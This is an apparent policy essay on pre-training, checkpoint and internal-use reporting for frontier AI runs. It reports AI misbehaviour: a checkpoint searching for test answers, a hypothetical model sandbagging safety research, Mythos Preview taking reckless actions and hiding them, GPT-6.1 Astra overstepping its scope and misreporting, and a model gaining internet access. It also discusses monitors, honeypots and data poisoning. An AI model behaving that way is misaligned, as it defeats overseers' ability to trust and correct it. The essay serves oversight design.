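Belfield asks for the start and end dates of training. The dates of reinforcement learning and internal use are worth adding, so that evaluators can see how much time they have. In the example, 21 days pass between the end of pre-training and the day staff start using the model, and 61 between the end of reinforcement learning and release. An outside group that learns this in February can hire people and build tests for June, which it could hardly do if it heard about the model in May. A national cybersecurity agency can also see when the weights will first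 be worth stealing.

A government can use the compute entry to determine which rules apply. The UK list includes the maximum compute the developer plans to use, which is more useful than an estimate. Estimates are often wrong for ordinary reasons, but if a run exceeds its stated maximum, someone at the company has decided to continue, and an overseer can ask who decided and what they knew.

A description of the data lets specialists look for particular dangers. Belfield's main example is biological sequence data, which could give a model abilities that are useful in medicine and in weapons. The quantity matters as well as the percentage, since even 0.2% of a 50-trillion-token dataset is 100 billion tokens. A biosecurity team that read this entry would want the test plan to include biological tests. The developer should also describe what it has done to prevent data poisoning, in which an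 attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves.

The expected capability is the most valuable entry and the least certain. Belfield wants developers to say whether the model will approach any risk threshold, and the UK list includes predictions of dangerous capabilities. A company could answer Belfield's question by writing, "We do not expect the model to reach our cyber threshold." For the example run, that would be true but quite misleading. The central forecast of 30% is well below the 50% threshold, but the top of the range is above it. A government that saw the range would ask the company to have the safeguards for that threshold ready by July, in case they are needed.

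Belfield also asks how the company will watch for danger during training, because even a careful forecast can miss something. The plan should say when the company will test the model, what result would make it stop training, and who has the authority to order the stop. Afterwards, anyone with the plan can check whether the tests took place. In the example, the company has promised six tests during pre-training, about 17 days apart, so it would have to explain a later report with only three results.

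The entry on evaluators covers who will do the testing, what resources they have and how many weeks they get. If a company has hired no outside evaluators, or has given outsiders only four days, it is much better to find out before training than from the model report. Some of the best tests also take a long time to arrange. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, much as in a randomised medical trial. Belfield notes that these studies provide better evidence than automated tests but can cost more and take longer. They are unlikely to happen if planning starts only once the model is finished.

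The cluster entry gives the site's location, owner, energy source and total computing capacity. It helps governments check that nobody is training a frontier model in secret, and it identifies the company responsible. One worry is that revealing the location would help attackers. Belfield replies that the location will be increasingly obvious anyway and, most convincingly, points out that gas turbines and power lines are visible in satellite images. Belfield also argues that a one-gigawatt cluster only makes economic sense for a frontier training run. That seems too strong, because reinforcement learning and everyday use by customers now consume a lot of computing too, so a huge site doesn't prove that a company is pre-training a model there.

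A reader should compare the security entry with the model's expected capability. RAND, a research institute, rates the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 might be adequate for a model like the company's last, but looks too low for one with a fair chance of crossing a cyber threshold. Belfield adds that governments can use the same entry to see where a company needs help, since the highest level requires far more staff vetting and tighter limits on who can access the hardware and software.

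The most demanding item on the UK list is an overall assessment of why the run is safe enough to start. The items in the table would be the evidence for it. The list also includes which outside experts and affected groups the developer has consulted. This information is harder to use, because a list of names doesn't show whether the developer took their advice.

### Forecasting a model from smaller ones

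The scaling laws that developers use to forecast the loss of a large model typically have the form:

loss = E + k × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and b describe how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. The developer chooses E, k and b so that the curve fits the small runs.

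The example company might have these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ | 1.845 | |
| 3 × 10²² | 1.666 | 0.179 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 1.542 | 0.124 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.454 | 0.088 |

Each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, and each drop in loss is about 0.7 times the previous drop. If that continues, the next two drops will be about 0.061 and 0.043. The full run, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is two steps beyond the last row, so its forecast loss is 1.454 − 0.061 − 0.043 = 1.350. The four small runs together use about 1% as much compute as the full one. A reader with this table can redo the forecast in a few minutes, which is a good reason to ask for the results of the small runs as well as the conclusion.

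Forecasts like this can be very good. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But the small runs have to resemble the large one. If the company changes the data mix or the model's design between the last row and the real run, it is using a curve fitted to a different model.

Capability is much harder to forecast than loss. If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but testers who look only at completed attacks see near-zero scores from small models and then a sudden jump. Forecasters usually address this by predicting the success rate for each step and using those rates to calculate the success rate for the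 whole attack. This works if testers can score the steps separately and if failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely, though in real attacks it often does.

Trends can also reverse. One test measured whether models judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person knew at the time. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but then GPT-4 did far better than all of them, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

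In practice, post-training causes the largest forecasting errors. A scaling law for pre-training loss does not predict how much reinforcement learning, new tools or longer reasoning will later add to a model's capabilities. Developers can fit separate trends for these, but they have less experience with them, and the methods change from one model to the next. The capability entry for the example run therefore has a wide range, while the company could give its loss to two decimal places with some confidence.

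The European Commission says that a developer arguing that its model poses no systemic risk should provide actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses. It also strongly advises the developer to give the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training techniques. A developer that accepts that its model poses systemic risk can leave all of this out, so the Commission gets the most advance information about the models that developers consider least dangerous.

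### Checking the entries against each other

Belfield's consistency check works because the entries all describe the same run. A reader can estimate the run's compute from the dates and the cluster, and separately from the number of parameters and tokens. The company's scaling law then gives the expected loss for that much compute.

Suppose the example company wants to stay below the American threshold. It files the true dates, cluster, dataset and forecast loss, but declares only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training compute and leaves out the number of parameters. A reader could make three calculations.

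- With 100,000 chips running for 100 days, the declared compute implies a utilisation of 10.4%. A company that spent this much on chips would not plan to waste nine tenths of their speed.
- With 50 trillion tokens, the declared compute implies 300 billion active parameters. That is possible, but it is a question the company can answer with one number.
- On the company's own curve, 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a loss of 1.37, and the filing forecasts 1.35. The gap looks tiny, but closing it takes more than three times the declared compute.

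An inconsistency could have an innocent explanation. The cluster might be running other jobs, the company might expect long breakdowns, or it might have found a better training method since the small runs. But the inconsistency still gives the overseer a short list of specific questions, most of which the company could answer from its own records within a day.

Belfield's list doesn't include the number of parameters, which weakens the check. Belfield suggests that readers could work it out because scaling laws imply an optimal combination of inputs. A common rule of thumb puts the most efficient ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers use far more data because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The example run uses 50 tokens per parameter, and the false filing implies 167, which is high but not absurd. A rule for these reports should require developers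 to state the number of active parameters.

A careful liar can also pass the check. If the company declared 30,000 chips, 300 billion parameters and a forecast loss of 1.37, all the numbers would be consistent with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the reader would need evidence from outside the report. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 30,000 chips need 42 megawatts and 100,000 need 140 megawatts. A difference that large should be visible at the power connection. So the check catches mistakes and lazy evasions well, and a determined liar has to falsify the whole report, including the parts that other people can see.

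### Burden and guesswork

Developers mainly object that reporting before training is a burden and that nobody knows enough at that stage to report anything useful.

Since companies already hold the information, Belfield expects writing it down to cost only a small fraction of what the run costs. At $2 per chip-hour, the pre-training in the example costs $480 million. Five people working on the report for two months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost about $420,000, less than a thousandth of the pre-training cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same point about risk assessments, which it says are already part of planning a frontier run.

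Still, a company that has the information may not be ready to sign a report. The dates may be with one team, the data with another and the capability forecast in a researcher's notebook, with caveats that a lawyer would want to discuss. Companies also change their plans late. If every change required a new filing and a new wait, the delays could be a far greater burden than the salaries of the people preparing the report. A sensible rule would let the company keep working while it amends its report, and would require an amendment only for large changes, such as a run that will exceed its compute ceiling or a new source of biological data.

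The complaint about guesswork applies mainly to the expected capability, the only item in the report that is truly a forecast. The company decides the compute, data, test plan, evaluators, cluster and security, and mostly decides the dates too. A company about to spend $480 million has presumably forecast the model's capability for its own purposes. If it has no idea whether the model will cross a threshold, its government should know that before training starts.

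Uncertainty limits what a government should do with the report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes rules that begin with advance notice, grow into a required risk assessment and might eventually require a regulator's approval, as some biological experiments and rocket launches do. A forecast of 15% to 55% against a threshold of 50% is good enough to decide which tests and safeguards to prepare, but it would be a poor basis for banning the run or promising that it is safe. The case for notice is therefore much stronger than the case for approval, at least until forecasts of dangerous capabilities improve.

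Forecasts are more likely to improve if developers have to make them in writing. A company that expects no consequences can protect itself with vague language, or with a range so wide that no result could contradict it. To discourage this, developers could be required to report a number and a range for each threshold, along with their previous forecasts and what happened. Medicine has a similar practice in clinical trial registration, where researchers state in advance what they will measure. After two or three models, a reader would know whether a company's 90% ranges contain the result nine times in ten or only half the time, and could interpret the next forecast accordingly.

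## Reports at checkpoints during training

A checkpoint report gives the results of one planned test of a model and lists whatever has changed since the plan. Comparing the results with the developer's forecast makes the forecast more useful. In its February filing, the example company promised six of these tests during pre-training and another before internal use. Each report arrives while the developer can still stop the run, change the data or tighten security. No law yet requires developers to send these reports to anybody, although the EU Code commits its signatories to testing during training.

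### Choosing the checkpoints

Engineers frequently save copies of a model during training, because a hardware fault could otherwise destroy weeks of work. Nobody could test all these copies properly, so there has to be a rule for choosing a few to test.

Most rules for when to test a model during training call for a test after a fixed amount of compute, such as every 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or each time total compute grows by a set multiple, such as every doubling. Anyone with the training plan can work out the test dates in advance, so a missed test is easy to spot. But compute is a poor guide to when to test after pre-training, because a little reinforcement learning can then add a lot of ability.

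Testing on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, catches improvements that use little compute. On its own, it is too slow for the example run, which finishes pre-training in 100 days. Testing can also happen when the model enters a new stage, such as on the first day staff use it. The risk changes at these points because the model gains new tools or users. But a developer can delay such a test by saying the old stage isn't finished.

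Developers can also run tests when something surprises them, such as a loss well below the forecast. These tests may be the most informative, but they are hard to enforce because the developer decides what counts as a surprise. It helps if the plan defines a surprise numerically.

Companies have mostly scheduled checkpoints by both compute and elapsed time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework of September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months regardless of compute. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double. Anthropic also aimed to have its warning tests triggered at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, which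 left room for a jump between tests.

OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 was stricter, promising tests at every doubling of compute. One argument for the shorter interval was that in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged within a fivefold increase in compute.

In 2024, Anthropic kept the factor of four but extended the calendar limit to six months. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, switched to risk reports every three to six months, each covering all the company's models. These reports let Anthropic assess its models and safeguards together, but they are no longer tied to a particular training run. If the example company published such reports on 15 February and 15 August 2027, none would be due during pre-training or reinforcement learning.

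Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 set a frequency for tests, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven did both. Amazon and Naver, for example, committed to scheduled tests but not to halting development if the tests found a danger.

To apply Anthropic's 2023 rule to the example run, suppose that the company's previous model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that better methods have since made each operation twice as effective. The new model uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it reaches four times the previous model's effective compute on day 20, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It reaches four times that level on day 80, at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The other row of the table uses trigger points that the company might choose under the EU Code: the steps it promised in February, just before staff start using the model, and the end of reinforcement learning.

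| Rule | Test dates in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 rule | 21 March, 20 May, 20 August |
| The company's own triggers under the EU Code | 17 March, 3 April, 20 April, 6 May, 23 May, 9 June, 30 June, 31 July |

Under Anthropic's old rule, nobody has to test the model between 20 May and 20 August. In that time it finishes pre-training, goes through all of its reinforcement learning and is available to staff for seven weeks. The gap arises because the rule spaces tests by multiples, so each test comes much later than the last.

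The EU schedule looks better mainly because the example company chose its triggers well. Another signatory could choose fewer and later ones. OpenAI applies the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so a model that nobody is using yet can fall outside that process.

A sensible rule would be to test the model at equal intervals of compute during pre-training and about every two weeks during reinforcement learning. It would add a test at each change of stage and whenever the loss falls below its forecast by a stated amount.

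### What goes into the report

Here is what the example company might file for its checkpoint of 20 April, halfway through pre-training.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Compute so far | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Loss | 1.371; forecast for this checkpoint 1.385 |
| Cyber tests | Completes 8% of simulated network attacks; gets 88% of single steps right |
| Unexpected behaviour | Searched the test machine for the answers in 3 of 2,000 sessions |
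| Departures from the plan | Biological sequences now 0.3% of the data, up from 0.2% |
| Pauses | 11 hours on 4 April, after a power fault |
| Revised forecast | 38% of attacks when finished (90% range: 22% to 58%) |
| Decision | Continue; cyber safeguards ready by 15 June instead of July; one written dissent attached |

The developer should forecast the loss separately for each checkpoint. The curve in the February filing describes finished runs, and it gives a loss of about 1.36 for a run of this size. But engineers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training, and the loss falls faster while they do. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is therefore somewhat worse than a finished model trained with the same compute, and a reader who compared it with the curve for finished runs would wrongly conclude that the run was going badly.

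In this case the model's loss is 0.014 below the forecast, which is about the improvement that doubling compute would produce on this part of the curve. If the company had defined a surprise as any improvement greater than half a doubling would produce, it would now have to run an extra test. The company should also explain a loss well above the forecast, since the cause might be corrupted data.

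The change in biological data is worth reporting, even if a company might think it too small to mention, because it adds 50 billion tokens of the material that worries biosecurity specialists most. The three sessions in which the model looked for the answers are also worth recording while such sessions are rare, so that readers can see whether the rate rises at the next checkpoint.

The entry on the decision should name who made it and the evidence they used. The date of the decision also matters under some companies' own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and after further tests concluded that it did. An overseer would want to know what stage the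 model had reached when OpenAI made each judgment, and which safeguards were already running.

The report also needs a deadline. If testing takes ten days and training continues, the model completes another tenth of its pre-training before anyone sees the results. Pausing training during the tests would cost about $4.8 million a day at the chip prices used earlier. It seems reasonable to let the run continue, require the report before the next checkpoint, and set the alarm threshold low enough to allow for the delay.

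### Testing a half-trained model

A base model continues text, so if testers ask it to break into a server, it may write a forum post about breaking into servers instead of trying to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that a benchmark might not be informative when run on an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

Testers can deal with part of this by fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint for a few days so that it follows instructions and uses tools. But this brings out less of the model's ability than months of reinforcement learning will. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore strong evidence that the ability is there, but a low score may only mean that nobody has drawn it out yet.

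The scores are also noisy. With 100 simulated attacks and a true success rate of 8%, chance alone would produce results from about 3% to 13%, so a rise from 8% to 12% between two checkpoints could be due to chance.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) found that some benchmark scores vary widely between neighbouring checkpoints. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging the scores from several consecutive checkpoints.

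In the same work, researchers used much smaller models to predict the benchmark scores of two models that had finished the main stage of pre-training but not the last one. The predictions were off by less than 2 points on four benchmarks and by an average of 4 points across all tasks. But the two larger models had only 7 and 13 billion parameters, and predicting benchmark scores is easier than predicting whether a model can carry out an attack.

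Some of the best tests take too long to finish between checkpoints. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies probe more deeply than automated tests, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but they need people and more time. By the time an uplift study of the 20 April checkpoint finished, the company would have a much stronger model.

Lighter tests are still useful for comparing models. The Forum describes relative assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already tested fully. At a checkpoint, the fair comparison is with the old model at the same stage of training. If the old model completed 3% of the simulated attacks at its halfway point and 12% when finished, then a score of 8% for the new model at its halfway point is a warning, even though it is below the old model's final score. Testers can also check individual skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as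 turning a known software flaw into a working exploit.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss is the one measurement that every developer already takes throughout pre-training, but companies rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

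The unit is log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss defined earlier. Raising e to the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the log-perplexities below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Same loss as giving every correct token |
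|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Nobody should compare these with the example run's 1.37, because the two developers measured different text.

Pachocki's case rests on the view that most of the many methods developers use harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, a measure of how well a model predicts data tracks the source of its later abilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the resulting proposal, in which each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand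 and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

He also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, doesn't lower the loss. Loss therefore misses large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

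Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole series. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so an overseer who received only loss figures would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. The post still welcomes the disclosure and urges other companies to follow. Among the reactions it collects is that of Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That seems to me the most serious problem for anyone who wants to set a safety limit based on loss.

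Cotra and Denain's fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A plot of loss against release dates can't show whether this explanation is right. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, and a series of checkpoint reports would supply the loss and compute figures needed to draw it.

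Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica summarises two of them: companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of the first problem. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which he considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. His results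 barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI tested only on code.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed using loss alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a shared threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Developers can publish checkpoint reports before these details are agreed. Every report during pre-training should include loss, which can trigger closer testing, but reports during reinforcement learning have to rely on tests of what the model does.

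### Permission to continue reinforcement learning

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, concern that later stage. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the documentation and reviews the guidelines call for.

In the documentation, the training team has to show how it checks data and scoring for flaws that would reward cheating, and whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. It also has to show that the sandbox, the closed environment where the model works, is secure. Finally, it needs monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and tamper-proof records of what the model did in training, evaluation and internal use.

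Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, pointing out any flaws in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. After that, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline. This protects well against neglect but less well against bad judgement, because the run continues if someone acknowledges an alert and wrongly dismisses it. A new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security hole, should also trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

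After a serious misalignment incident, researchers look for the cause with experiments, such as removing one part of the training and seeing whether the behaviour persists. OpenAI says it should notify affected third parties as soon as possible and, once the investigation ends, publish the findings and the changes it makes.

These guidelines would produce most of the material for a good checkpoint report. The dissent would be especially valuable to an overseer, because it comes from someone who knows the run and whose job is to find flaws in the case for continuing. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the public learns of an incident only after the investigation. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expects them to change.

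### A pause as a report would record it

When the guidelines came out, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. It was the company's second pause in two months, after the two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

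A mid-run report on the September pause would begin with those facts and add the details that an overseer needs to judge the response:

- which checkpoint was running, and how much compute it had used
- what the model reached on the internet, and for how long
- whether a monitor or a person noticed, and how long it took to stop the run
- whether the company kept the weights from that period or went back to an earlier copy
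- who approved the restart, and on what evidence

The question about the weights is easy to overlook. If reinforcement learning rewarded the model for work that depended on its internet access, the model may have learned to seek that access again, and closing the connection would not undo what it learned.

Pauses also disrupt other people's plans, so the report should give a revised schedule. If the example company stopped for 11 days in April, pre-training would end on 20 June instead of 9 June. Unless the company also delayed internal use, there would be 10 days for testing before staff got the model, instead of 21, although the outside evaluators had booked three weeks in June. The idle chips would cost about $53 million, so managers would be under pressure to make up the time, and shortening the tests is an obvious way to do it.

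### A flaw that grows during training

Some flaws develop gradually, and a report on only the finished model would not show how. Suppose the example company's finished model does worse work on safety research than on other research and gives no sign of it. On matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the graded items when the instructions describe the work as safety research and 16% when they describe it as capabilities research.

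Suppose also that the company made the same comparison at earlier checkpoints. On 30 June the scores were 10% and 12%, a gap of two points, and by 31 July the gap had grown to six. Staff used the model throughout July, while the gap was widening.

A test of the final model would show the gap but not that it had grown during reinforcement learning. With results from a series of checkpoints, researchers can see when the behaviour started to spread, look at what the model was training on at the time, and perhaps resume from an earlier copy. An overseer could also ask why the company had continued.

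Catching such a gap early takes a lot of testing. Testers need roughly 250 graded items of each kind to tell 10% from 16% with reasonable confidence, and about 2,000 to tell 10% from 12%. A checkpoint report should state how many items the testers used, since finding no gap in 100 items is weak evidence that none exists.

### What outside evaluators have been promised

In 2025 outsiders usually saw a model when it was nearly ready for release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before deployment. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about the model made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A checklist like this would suit checkpoints because a developer could update its answers every few weeks with little effort.

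OpenAI has since promised to let third parties assess the safety of models still in training and development, Wallstreetcn reported on 23 September 2026. OpenAI's guidelines, published five days later, call for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case. The embedded assessments it announced in November will go further, with evaluators working inside the company.

Evaluators who are given access may still not be free to share what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see unpublished evidence but kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers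 move faster. An evaluator who works inside a company during training will see even more of this kind of material, so the evaluator and the company need to agree before the run starts on what the evaluator may report, to whom and how soon.

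## Reports on models used inside the company before release

A developer's staff may have been using a model for months before its release report appears. If the company never releases the model, no release report appears. Anthropic and OpenAI each provided an example in 2026.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat those six weeks as a warning in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release. Its own staff were already using the model before the company explained these capabilities and restrictions.

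Anthropic was also learning how Claude Mythos Preview behaved, and an overseer would have wanted that information in March. A forum post, *claude mythos preview system card*, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says it used the model broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and a few times earlier versions seemed to hide that they had.

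OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not go ahead, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done.

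Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be making it. A company that shelves a model can still use it internally to write code or generate training data for a successor. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its actions could do more damage in that work than in a chat window. The state laws don't require a transparency report for an unreleased model, so the public would have to rely on the company to volunteer whether staff had used the model and whether they stopped.

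### Which models count

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or infrastructure. These include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. The paper rejects the definition used in most earlier work, which covers only systems available solely to the organisation that built them. It includes models that customers can also use, because they can still sabotage their successors. The paper calls a model that only the developer can use an "unreleased model", and treats what a thief could do with it as a related but separate problem.

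Delaney and colleagues say a system needs a report if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out.

| Case | Only the developer has access | Does privileged tasks | Riskier than released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger unreleased model that writes training code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
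| Released model that writes training code, with the usual safeguards | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Stronger unreleased model that only drafts emails | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The middle row is unclear because Delaney and colleagues include "expanded access" in their definition of internal use but leave it out of their test for scope. It is also the most important row. The example run's model becomes public on 1 October 2027, and under the traditional definition, reporting on internal use would stop that day, even though the developer will presumably go on using the model to build the next one.

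Using an unreleased model for emails matters less than using it for code, but staff who have a stronger model for emails will soon try it on code. A sensible rule would cover every unreleased frontier model that staff use and every released one that does privileged tasks.

### What to disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions for developers into four categories.

| Category | What the developer discloses | What a reader can learn |
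|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal inference; areas where it is much stronger | How far the company is ahead of what the public can see |
| Usage | Tasks; how long it works without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews | How much damage a failure could do |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; how the developer stress-tested them; results of misalignment tests and of tests of whether monitors can follow its reasoning | Whether the protection matches the risk |
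| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; who has access | Whether a few people could misuse the model unnoticed |

The share of inference compute belongs under capabilities because a model can do more when it runs with more compute. The model's family also matters because, if the model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can guess what safety training it had.

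An internal-use report adds most to the reports at other milestones by describing how the company uses the model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. A high score on a coding test matters more if the model works for days at a time on training code that nobody reads.

Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not disclose everything at once, and put four items first:

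- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the model's capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

They chose these items because they judged the benefits high and the burden low. They defend the first three mainly by pointing out that companies already disclose, or have promised to disclose, something similar, which also suggests that those three would add little. The fourth is newer and more valuable, because errors or sabotage could pass into the next model if no person reads the work. It is also the item companies would least like to publish, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that it may have to go privately to regulators.

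The list has a serious gap because it includes the behaviours a company watches for but not the ones it has seen. Charnock and colleagues discuss recent incidents as useful information but leave them out of both their full table and their short list. Delaney and colleagues ask for reports of any worrying behaviour during internal use, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. These reports should be a fifth priority. Worrying behaviour during internal use was the most revealing thing Anthropic had to report about Mythos Preview.

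Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit covers cases where a company misses a change or won't admit to it.

### Letting the depth follow the risk

Delaney and colleagues wrote their standard for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, so that one report could meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The standard covers two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an insider who misuses, steals or alters a model. For each danger, the company bases its argument on means, motive and opportunity.

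The model's own means include its hacking skill and its ability to hide its reasoning. Evidence about its motive comes from logs of its real work and from honeypot tests, which present what looks to the model like a chance to misbehave unobserved. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and on how well monitors catch misbehavior.

The argument "it isn't able to" weakens as models become more capable. "It wouldn't get away with it" holds only while the controls work, so someone has to keep testing them by attacking them. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Delaney and colleagues expect "it wouldn't want to" to matter most in the long run, though it is the hardest to show, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Anthropic accidentally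 trained Mythos Preview against the model's own written reasoning and was unsure how much this had affected the final model.

A company following the standard checks whether anything has undermined its last safety case, such as a jump in capability or a serious security incident. If so, it has 14 days to send an update. The update is comprehensive if the case has largely failed and targeted if only part of it has. If nothing has changed for three months, the company sends a routine report that can mostly reaffirm the previous one. This helps regulators as much as it helps companies, because a long report then means something has happened.

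The 14-day rule would have required a full report on Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A fixed reporting schedule alone could easily have missed the model. Anthropic's periodic risk report was dated February, the month internal use began, and a separate risk update on Mythos Preview followed in April.

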